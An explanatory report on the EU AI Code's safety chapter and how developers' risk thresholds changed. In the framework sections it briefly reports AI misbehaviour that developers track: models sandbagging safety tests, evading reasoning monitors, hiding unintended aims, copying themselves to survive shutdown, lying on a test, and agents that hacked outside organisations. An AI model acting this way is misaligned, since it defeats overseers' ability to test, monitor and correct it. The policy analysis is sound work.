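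**Forecasts.** For every risk with tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far (Measure 1.1). It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. Suppose Larkfield expects to reach its next biological tier within nine months, but the safeguards it has promised for that tier will take eighteen months to build. The AI Office would see the gap in the forecast while there is still time to act. Larkfield could speed up the safeguards or delay the model. It could also raise the tier, but it would have to explain the timing of that change.

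**Government influence.** The framework must describe whether input from outside actors, including governments, affects decisions to develop, release or use a model, and by what process. The Model Report must state whether such input informed the decision about that model. If an American agency had asked Larkfield to hold back a model, or encouraged it to release one, and this influenced the decision, the AI Office should learn of it, subject to any redactions that national security law requires. That could help explain why a threshold changed, although the disclosure duty doesn't limit such influence.

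Companies must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests (Appendix 3.5). The evaluators need enough time and suitable access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. For most tests, the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate. Companies send any available reports from these evaluators to the AI Office with the Model Report. The evaluators can't change a company's risk tiers, but their tests can show that a model has already reached one.

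A company is exempt if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. How this works in practice therefore depends largely on who counts as qualified and independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about that question.

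Some outside testing continues after a model launches. Under Measure 3.5, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. Companies can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of a finding by no more than 30 business days. Evaluators could therefore publish evidence that a company has misjudged whether its model has reached a tier.

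**Framework reviews.** A company must review its framework every 12 months, counted from the date it places the model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, which could be a serious incident or a marked increase in capabilities. The review covers whether the company has followed its framework and whether the framework will suit the models it expects to have over the next 12 months. Because the framework must remain state of the art, a company may have to respond when others develop better tests or safeguards. The review does not require tiers to get stricter over time, and a company could conclude that experience justifies a higher tier.

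The Model Report adds a more specific check by requiring the company to name in advance the conditions under which its justification would fail. Larkfield might write that its decision depends on no one finding a general way to bypass its biological filters. If someone finds one, Larkfield must update the report and reassess the risk, and it would struggle to argue that the discovery didn't matter. Even without such an event, a company must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months.

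### Lighter duties for "similarly safe or safer" models

Some models are exempt from part of this scrutiny. Appendix 2 allows a company to compare a new model with a "safe reference model", one risk at a time. The new model qualifies as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

- the company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm;
- its scores on relevant benchmarks are no higher, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk;
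- the company knows of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

A company doesn't have to appoint outside evaluators for a qualifying model or give them access to it after launch. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company still needs risk tiers and a decision that the risk is acceptable.

A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. But a model that was on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025 can also serve, if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A company can therefore use an older model's risk as a baseline without ever having justified that risk to the AI Office. In practice this matters most for small or cheap models, because a new flagship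 will usually score higher than its predecessor and fail the benchmark condition. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to apply the full duties to the models that relied on it.

The public may see little of this. Under Measure 10.2, companies have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a Model Report summary for a similarly safe or safer model, or a framework summary if all their models are in that category. CSET criticised these conditions in July 2025 for significantly reducing outside scrutiny. The AI Office can also receive a more precise description of a tier than the one researchers compare from year to year.

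### The same model under two sets of tiers

Suppose Larkfield has drafted two sets of biological tiers that use the same safeguards and differ only in when those safeguards start. "Novices" are the biology graduates from Larkfield's study, and each multiple compares graduates who used the model with graduates who had only the internet.

| Tier | Low version | High version | Safeguards in both |
|---|---|---|---|
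| 1 | The model matches the average specialist on a written test of laboratory problems | Novices succeed at the practical task five times as often | Filters on biological conversations; account monitoring |
| 2 | Novices succeed at the practical task twice as often | Novices succeed as often as trained specialists | Identity checks for advanced biology; no general way round the filters after 2,000 hours of outside testing |
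| 3 | Specialists finish a design task in half the usual time | Specialists finish it in a tenth of the usual time | No general release; access only for vetted institutions |

Larkfield's model beats the average specialist on the written test, makes novices 2.5 times as likely to succeed and saves specialists a fifth of their time. Under the low version, the model is in tier 2, so Larkfield can't launch it without identity checks and the 2,000 hours of testing. Under the high version, the model hasn't reached tier 1, so Larkfield doesn't have to provide any biological safeguards.

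Both drafts satisfy the formal requirements of Measure 4.1. They define tiers by what the model can do or help people do, tie each tier to a measurement, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They also describe the safeguards for each tier, as Measure 1.1 requires. Larkfield can attach a forecast to either draft.

The AI Office could still question the high version on several grounds, starting with the definition of the risk. Appendix 1.4 includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", and a model that raises novices' success from 12% to 30% arguably does that. Larkfield would have to explain why this is acceptable without any safeguards. It might answer that the laboratory task is easier than making a real weapon, or that an attacker would still have to obtain materials. Those are serious arguments, but Larkfield would need evidence for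 them.

The safety margin is a more technical weakness. With only 50 people in each group, the result of 2.5 has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 5.9, so the study can't rule out that the model has already passed the high version's first tier, at five. Measure 4.1 requires Larkfield to allow for this kind of uncertainty and for attackers who get more out of the model than its testers did. A cautious company would treat tier 1 as reached or run a larger study. Larkfield could reply that the chapter doesn't prescribe a 95% interval or any specific margin.

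The office could also compare Larkfield with its competitors. If Larkfield's model does as well on biological benchmarks as the three models in METR's sample, whose developers applied safeguards as a precaution, Larkfield is proposing to do less than those developers did in 2025. That is probably the best evidence that Larkfield's tier is not "appropriate", but its strength depends on those developers keeping their tiers where they are.

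The low version is also open to criticism. A written test may be a poor measure of what people can do in a laboratory, and Appendix 3 requires tests whose results carry over to the real world. If Larkfield kept the low tiers but replaced the filters and identity checks with a ban on weapons research in its terms of use, the AI Office would have stronger grounds for objecting than it has against a high tier, because Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are sufficiently robust against deliberate attempts to defeat them.

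## Which developers signed, which refused, and did signing make a difference?

Only signatories commit to the tiers and reports in the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had 26 names, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories to the whole Code. It listed xAI, which makes the Grok models, separately because xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

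The Commission's list doesn't include a reason for the drop. Signatories can withdraw, but the Commission also lists only companies that agree to be named, so a company's absence doesn't prove that it withdrew or never signed.

Six of the 21 develop models advanced enough for the chapter to matter: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The rest include IBM, Cohere and smaller European firms such as Pleias and LINAGORA, and most of them probably have no systemic-risk model. They can still sign the chapter if they specify which of their models they will apply it to. Counting xAI, there are seven developers whose signature could affect a catastrophic-risk threshold. All are American except Mistral, which is French.

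The EU's separate code on labelling AI-generated content has far more signatories. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission names Meta among them. Because that code only covers labelling, Meta's signature has no bearing on its thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks.

### Why Meta refused and xAI signed one chapter

Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code came out, that it would not sign. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". According to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*, he also pointed to "Stop the Clock", a petition from 40 large businesses.

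Meta has a point that the Code goes beyond the Act, since the risk tiers, safety margins and 20 business days of outside testing don't appear in Article 55. A defender of the Code would answer that these are ways of carrying out the Act's duties, and that a company can choose others. Meta's complaint about uncertainty is weaker. The chapter does leave "acceptable" undefined, but a company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55, which is vaguer, and gives up a method of compliance that the Commission has already confirmed as adequate.

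xAI's objection was narrower. TechInformed reported that the company accused the rest of the Code of "overreach". The rest consists of the transparency and copyright chapters, so xAI's objection doesn't concern thresholds. It accepted the only chapter about catastrophic risk.

Neither company had changed its position by September 2026, and no reliable report since then shows a change. Meta does accept some voluntary commitments, however. It signed the labelling code and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that President Trump published on 29 September 2026. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, the other signatories of the Accord were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Nvidia.

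Meta also can't avoid the Act's heavier duties by publishing its models' weights, the learned values that let anyone run a model. Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, it had not decided whether to publish the weights. The extra time Meta has for Llama 3.1 doesn't apply to its newer models.

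### No Chinese names on the list

TechInformed noted that the first list had no Chinese companies, and the September 2026 list had none either. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and Huawei are all missing.

The absence of Chinese developers from the list of signatories does not show that they all refused. A company may have signed without agreeing to be listed, or it may not place its largest models on the EU market itself. But a Chinese developer that sells a systemic-risk model in the EU and has not signed is in the same legal position as Meta.

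### What a signature changes

Article 55 applies to both Google, which signed the Code, and Meta, which did not. The AI Office can check Google's conduct against the Code, but it has no agreed text for Meta, so it depends more on the company's own account of its measures. The European Commission has warned non-signatories about extra requests for information, which could also cover changes to a model after its release.

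A developer gets the advantages of signing only for the chapters it signs. xAI can rely on the Code for its systemic-risk duties, but must show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

Signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). But signing doesn't protect a company from investigation. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

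A signature covers only the version of the Code that the company signed. The AI Office plans to review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version. A company that signed the 2025 version could presumably decline a stricter one.

Meta's current framework gives an idea of what a non-signatory might have to explain. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (April 2026) announced a broader and "more rigorous" version of the company's earlier framework. The new version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It has no category for harmful manipulation, which every signatory must assess, and none for radiological or nuclear weapons.

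If the AI Office asked about manipulation, Meta could point to its cyber section, which includes large-scale fraud and scams where AI chooses the victims and writes the messages. That covers part of the Code's manipulation category, but it wouldn't cover a model that is unusually good at changing voters' opinions.

Meta's rules for choosing risks make this gap hard to close. Meta includes an outcome only if it is plausible, catastrophic, not achievable at that scale without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Political manipulation usually works gradually, so it would tend to fail the last test. Meta says it handles gradual harms through other processes, and it could describe those to the AI Office instead.

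The office would have to argue in reply that manipulation is a systemic risk of this particular model, and that Meta had therefore failed to assess a risk covered by Article 55. It can skip that argument with a signatory, because signatories have agreed to the Code's list of risks, which includes manipulation. Meta never agreed to the list, and the Act doesn't contain it.

### The frameworks side by side

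In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers with the Code: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) sets each company's thresholds beside Measure 4.1, which covers risk tiers and acceptance. Two other tables, *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) and *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), cover which risks the companies consider and how they decide on a release. The tables identify a dated safety framework for every company except the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

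These tables are more useful as a baseline than as a test of whether signing made a difference. They use Anthropic's framework from May 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025, before the final Code existed. Meta's is from 14 July 2025, four days after the Code came out and four days before Kaplan's post. Only the Google DeepMind and xAI versions date from after those companies signed.

The Future of Life Institute also summarises Measure 4.1 as requiring "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk" for every identified risk. The chapter itself is less strict, so anyone who graded companies against the summary might find more failures than the AI Office would.

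Newer frameworks from xAI and Meta allow a closer comparison. xAI (2025) wrote its December 2025 framework to comply with a California law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 (xAI, 2026) follows the Code much more closely.

| | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position on the chapter | Signed | Signed | Refused |
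| Biological and chemical weapons | Model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | No figure | Example: at least 80% safe responses, and 40% under attack |
| Cyber offence | No figure; relies on basic refusals | No figure; adds filters and monitoring | 75% success on simple hacking challenges triggers harder tests |
| Loss of control | Model must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | No figure | Names two outcomes to prevent: losing the ability to test a model before release, or to monitor it in use |
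| Harmful manipulation | No category | Named as a main risk, with no section of its own | No category; large-scale scams come under cyber |

The Code influenced xAI's choice of risks. In footnotes to its June 2026 framework, xAI credits the Code's Safety and Security chapter for the framework's terms and four main risk areas. One of these areas, harmful manipulation, was not a category in the previous version. xAI also adopted the Code's decision rule, including the safety margin and the judgement on overall risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk-tier section for each of the Code's four specified risks.

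At the same time, xAI removed the only numbers that outsiders could have checked. It says it reviews "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but it doesn't publish the tiers.

xAI's old numbers would not have worked as tiers under the Code, because tiers must be based on capabilities. How often a model refuses a question depends on its safeguards, and how often it lies is a tendency rather than a capability. The dishonesty limit was also lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of the test's cases would have passed. xAI could still have kept both figures as additional criteria. It may have sent the AI Office more precise tiers in its unredacted framework. If so, the regulator knows more about xAI's thresholds than it did in 2025, even though less is now public.

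Meta, which refused to sign, publishes more detail. Its cyber assessment begins with simple hacking challenges, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and the model gets ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta treats it as "moderate or lower" risk. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and won't deploy it in that form until Meta has run harder tests.

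This first test is fairly sensitive because it allows ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model with a 13% chance of solving a challenge per attempt has about a 75% chance of solving it at least once. The later tests are much harder. For example, a model could confirm a "high" rating by completely breaking into a realistic corporate network of several machines without setting off any alarms.

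Meta's biological figures are less reassuring. Meta gives them as examples of its acceptance criteria for models above "moderate" risk, and says it may raise them where the danger is greater. But a model could meet the 40% figure and still give unsafe responses to up to 60% of the questions on a biological-weapons test when users try common ways around its safeguards. That seems a low standard for a model that could substantially help someone make a weapon.

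Meta has also applied its thresholds to a real release. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) rated the model "high risk" before safeguards, though not for loss of control. Meta released the model after concluding that its safeguards had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". So at least one non-signatory has thresholds that current models reach, and applies safeguards when they do.

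### Do signatories have stricter thresholds?

The public documents don't show that signing made a difference. xAI's threshold allowed unsafe answers to 1 question in 20, while Meta's 80% threshold allows them to 1 in 5. But the companies used different questions, and a small difference in how obviously dangerous those questions are could account for the whole fourfold gap. xAI has since withdrawn its figure.

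The answer also depends on which companies the signatories are compared with. Signatories look much stricter if DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud count as non-signatories, because the Future of Life Institute's tables list a framework for every signatory they cover but for only one of the four other companies. But not signing is very unlikely to explain the Chinese companies' lack of published frameworks, since the leading American developers published theirs well before the Code existed.

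Without the Chinese companies, the tables include four signatories and one non-signatory, Meta. Even if a fair ranking of the five by strictness put Meta last, that would be weak evidence that signing made a difference, because there would be a one in five chance of that result if signing and strictness were unrelated. Adding Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral would reduce the chance to one in eight, which is still weak evidence, and would require comparable thresholds from all eight companies.

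Even a large difference between the thresholds of signatories and non-signatories wouldn't show that signing caused it, because the companies chose whether to sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had safety frameworks, so they had less to change if they signed. A company with looser thresholds, or one that disliked showing its reasoning to a regulator, had more reason to refuse. Signatories could therefore have stricter thresholds on average even if the Code had changed nothing.

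The Code may also have influenced Meta, even though Meta refused to sign it. Meta might have written its larger and more detailed framework of April 2026 partly to prepare for explaining its measures to the Commission. It might equally have been responding to California's law, to its competitors or to its own more capable models. If the Code did push Meta to improve, comparing Meta with the signatories would understate the Code's effect.

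Comparing a company's framework with its own earlier version avoids some of these difficulties, because a company's general attitude to risk is less likely to change within a year than to differ from a competitor's. xAI is the most useful case because it objected to much of the Code but still signed this chapter. Between December 2025 and June 2026, xAI's framework gained a risk category and a fuller procedure for deciding on releases, both of which the company had committed to when it signed. It published no lower capability threshold in either version, so outsiders can't tell whether its safeguards now start earlier.

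## What changed in developers' frameworks after the Code?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a safety framework in the months before the Code and a new text afterwards. Much of what OpenAI changed was the wording.

### OpenAI's old thresholds have new names

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" in weapons or cyberattacks needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate for that level.

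On 28 May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI describes it as the public summary of the framework that the Code requires, and also uses it to comply with California's law. The older Preparedness Framework is still in force. OpenAI's announcement of the new document said that the older one "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

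| Danger | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, upper level | Critical: "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", without human help | Tier 3: same text |
| Cyberattacks, lower level | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | Tier 2: nearly the same text, with "uplift to small organizations" added |
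| Biological and chemical weapons, upper level | Critical: helps an expert develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector" | Tier 3: same text |
| Biological and chemical weapons, lower level | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | Tier 2: same text |
| AI that acts on its own | High: like giving each researcher a "mid-career research engineer assistant" | Tier 2: does an expert's work and can evade monitoring |
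| Harmful manipulation | No category | A category without a published tier |

A zero-day exploit is an attack through a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI has in effect renamed High as Tier 2 and Critical as Tier 3. The only notable change to the definitions is that the lower cyber tier now refers to "small organizations". This could narrow the tier, because a model that helped only a large state agency might no longer count. More likely, OpenAI is just naming the attackers it worries about at this level, since large agencies have fewer bottlenecks to remove.

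The examples OpenAI gives for this tier are more demanding than the definition. They include running long, stealthy campaigns, which a model might be unable to do even if it could automate finding software flaws. If OpenAI's testers treated the examples as requirements, the threshold would have risen.

Tier 1 has no counterpart in the Preparedness Framework, but it doesn't make safeguards start earlier, because OpenAI doesn't attach any particular safeguard to it. For cyberattacks, Tier 1 covers models that are about as helpful as public sources or that give some technical help with known methods.

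OpenAI sharply lowered the harm figures in its framework between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, it counted harm as severe only if thousands of people would die or be gravely injured, or if the damage would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2026 document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. But a model's tier depends on its capabilities, and OpenAI left the capability descriptions almost unchanged, so the lower figures don't by themselves trigger any safeguard earlier. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports the same two figures in California's law, and they don't come from the Code.

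### OpenAI's additions: loss of control and manipulation

OpenAI's list of risks changed more than its triggers did. In April 2025, OpenAI had no thresholds for a model that deliberately underperforms in safety tests, undermines its own safeguards or copies itself to survive a shutdown. It called these dangers "Research Categories", which it was studying but which did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. The 2026 document covers much of this under loss of control and sets out three tiers. At Tier 2, a model can do work broadly equivalent to an expert's and can reliably evade detection, even by monitors that read its reasoning. At Tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can't rule out that it is evading human control.

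OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern AI self-improvement, but doesn't mark which parts those are. Tier 2 also seems to require both expert-level work and evasion. If so, a model that could do an experienced engineer's job but couldn't hide what it was doing would stay in Tier 1. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model as useful as a mid-career research engineer already counts as High for self-improvement, which requires OpenAI to tighten its security. The trigger in the document OpenAI wrote for regulators may therefore come later than the one in the Preparedness Framework.

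Harmful manipulation is also new to OpenAI's current documents, although the company used to track a similar risk, persuasion. OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework three months before the final Code, in a revision announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under that revision, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it passes five tests, based partly on Meta's. One of these tests, like one of Meta's, tends to exclude gradual harms. Yet OpenAI, which signed the Code, now has a manipulation category, while Meta still has none.

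The Code requires tiers for all four risks, but OpenAI's framework has tables of tiers for only three. For the fourth, manipulation, it has a short paragraph that mentions "this risk tier" without describing one. OpenAI argues that the best way to deal with influence operations may be to monitor a model after release rather than test it beforehand. It also says that it currently estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks, and that its approach to manipulation is at an early stage.

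OpenAI could answer that this document is only a summary. The AI Office should hold the full framework, which might contain a manipulation tier. That would explain the missing table, but it would less easily explain the missing risk estimates, because on that point OpenAI is describing what it does rather than what it chooses to publish.

The argument for monitoring has some merit, because a team watching for suspicious activity could spot a campaign that uses thousands of accounts, while a test of single conversations may reveal little about it. But a company can both test and monitor, and the Code asks for an assessment before release.

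OpenAI also added nuclear and radiological weapons to its weapons category, as the Code does, but it didn't add a threshold for them. Tiers 2 and 3 refer only to biological and chemical threats. OpenAI says that much of the information about building a nuclear weapon is classified, so it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. In April 2025, it listed nuclear and radiological weapons as a research category, and it is still developing its threat models for them.

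### What happens when an OpenAI model reaches a tier

The Preparedness Framework specifies what OpenAI must do at each threshold. For example, before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the High threshold for biological weapons, it must have strong security and safeguards against misuse. The public summary doesn't match safeguards to tiers, although the Code requires the full framework to outline which safeguards apply at each tier. In the summary, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Its promise to halt development at the top threshold appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

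Most of the other new material concerns procedure. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models in the EU, and its board oversees the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI will assess the framework at least every 12 months and consider every six months whether to update the Model Reports for its most capable models. It will publish a changelog, with reasons, within 30 days of any material update. These procedures follow the Code closely and should make it easier for the AI Office to hold someone responsible, but they don't affect what triggers a safeguard.

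The summary also describes a safety margin. If OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it may treat the model as having reached it. OpenAI says it has already done this, so the practice predates the summary.

Several companies use some of the same language. xAI's June 2026 framework contains the phrase "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", which also appears in the document OpenAI published a month earlier. The companies may simply have read one another's documents or written for the same regulators, so shared phrases are poor evidence that they have adopted the same thresholds.

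### Google DeepMind's new category

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from February 2025, covered misuse and "deceptive alignment", in which a model hides aims that its developer didn't intend. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises it. Version 3.0, released on 22 September 2025, ten weeks after the Code and after Google had signed it, added a threshold for "harmful manipulation". The Code uses the same name for this risk.

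Google DeepMind (2025) attributed the update to its work with experts in industry, academia and government, lessons from earlier versions, and "evolving best practices". The last could include the Code, but could equally mean other companies' frameworks.

A model reaches Google's new threshold if people could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. When asked how it was addressing this risk, Google said it had developed a new set of tests that included human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

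Google DeepMind (2026) described its method the following March. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets material that doesn't involve AI, one uses a model explicitly steered towards manipulation, and one uses a model without that steering. Afterwards, the researchers measure changes in attitudes and behaviour, then debrief everyone. They assess how well the model manipulates people and how readily it tries. The method shows that a developer can test for some kinds of manipulation before release, although it doesn't reproduce a national election campaign. Because the Code requires state-of-the-art tests, the AI Office could ask OpenAI why it doesn't run similar ones.

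Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches Google's threshold must go through the same process as one that reaches the weapons or cyber threshold. Google develops safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case, an argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It can release the model outside the company only after an internal body approves.

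Google calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory" and warns that it "may be substantially changed over time". OpenAI used the same phrase about its manipulation tier six weeks later. Google also doesn't publish the test result that would count as reaching the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close its current models are.

### A lower trigger and stronger security at Google

Google published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026. The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that this was the only version Google released without a press release, but the changes were larger than readers might expect from a minor version number.

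Earlier versions of Google's framework used "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm. Version 3.1 adds "tracked capability levels" for lesser dangers. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the new level covers models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". When a model reaches it, Google must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and approve any general release, but it doesn't have to write a safety case.

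This is the clearest example of a lower trigger in the three companies' public documents. Its practical effect is uncertain because Google doesn't define "significant" or "severe" in numbers. If Google already filtered dangerous biology questions on all its models, the new level might add only another assessment.

Google didn't add a lower level for cyberattacks or manipulation. Anterola and colleagues quote the cyber threshold from version 3.0 of Google's framework as "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale", and the wording is identical in version 3.1.

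Google raised the recommended level of security for models that reach its weapons, cyber or manipulation thresholds. It uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, that ranks how well a company protects its models against theft. The new "Security Level 2+" starts from RAND's second level and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Examples include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. The Code's security commitment covers much the same attackers, so this is one of the closest matches between a changed safeguard and the Code.

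However, Google can accept weaker security than recommended if it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or if Google judges that the benefits of releasing the model's weights outweigh the risks. The Code's only exemption is narrower, so Google couldn't rely on all of these exceptions for a model the Code covers.

Google also tightened its rules on loss of control. Until April 2026, it treated misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, as an exploratory area. Version 3.1 of its framework adds a level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google can't rule out that they could seriously undermine human control. At that level, Google must periodically assess the risks, including those from high-risk uses inside the company. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards, such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

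Google still has some flexibility in how it applies its thresholds. It sets "alert thresholds" slightly below the critical levels to get an early warning. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the critical level is still distant and the risk acceptable, it may update the alert threshold. This makes sense if the original test was too easy, but it also lets Google change a threshold after a model has reached it.

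### Anthropic's voluntary policy became looser

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect two months before the final Code. In it, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The idea dates from the policy's first version, in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in that version to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

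Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

What Anthropic recommends for all developers differs greatly from what it plans to do itself when models are most dangerous. One example is a model that could replace the few specialists who know how to create a new biological weapon. Anthropic recommends that developers make it unlikely that even a well-resourced group could steal or misuse such a model, which would probably require RAND's fourth security level. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections "at least as strong as" those it already has for models that help with known weapons, and to extend them to more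 types of use.

Anthropic makes a firmer commitment for models that help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It will maintain or improve its existing protections, including filters, access controls and security. The change therefore affects how Anthropic handles future dangers more than it affects current safeguards.

Anthropic's reason is that a cautious company acting alone might make the world less safe. If it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the cautious company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. This argument is serious, but it depends on how competitors would respond, and it is convenient for a company that doesn't want to stop. Anthropic would prefer that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all frontier developers. The Code gives the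 AI Office part of that role, but because companies still set their own risk tiers, the Code doesn't assure Anthropic that its competitors will be as strict.

At least one trigger also moved up. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), its policy had two thresholds for automated AI research from March 2025, one for fully automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically speeding up progress. The July 2026 version has a single threshold. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation.

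On 10 February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the old entry-level threshold but that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". The rewritten policy took effect two weeks later. It has a separate threshold for AI systems that could plausibly sabotage important work, which partly fills the gap left by the old threshold. For systems that reach the new threshold, Anthropic promises to report on their abilities and tendencies, its monitoring, and the level of risk.

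Version 2.2 of the policy acknowledged that models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks could pose serious risks, but left the threshold undecided. Anterola and colleagues point out that version 3.0 dropped the category without resolving the question. The table of thresholds in version 3.4 doesn't include it either.

In May 2026, Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to "better track the threat model of concern". This change is harder to classify because it is unclear from this phrase whether a model would now reach the threshold sooner or later.

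Under its new policy, Anthropic promises less than before about what it will decide, but it must report more about its decisions. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted version. If Anthropic heavily redacts a report on models that cross the automated-research threshold, an outside reviewer must examine it and publish an assessment.

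### How a signatory can loosen its policy and still follow the Code

The Code applies to the framework that a company gives the AI Office, which may not be its best-known safety policy. Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework* shortly before California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The company describes this document as its framework for that law "and other regulatory requirements", and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The Responsible Scaling Policy now states that Anthropic will use separate documents where the law requires something more or different.

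The compliance framework covers cyber offence, all four types of weapon the Code lists, and AI sabotage and loss of control. It has a tiered system for evaluating models against these risks. Anterola and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that Anthropic has no cyber threshold, though they are right that its voluntary policy lacks one. Anthropic may have felt free to drop cyber from the voluntary policy because it had covered the subject in the compliance framework two months earlier.

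Anthropic did not include harmful manipulation in the risks it listed when it announced the compliance framework. It still needs a manipulation tier because it has signed the whole Code, but it could put one in the version for the AI Office without announcing it.

A signatory can also loosen the framework it submits, but must tell the AI Office why. The Code doesn't require each version to be as strict as the last.

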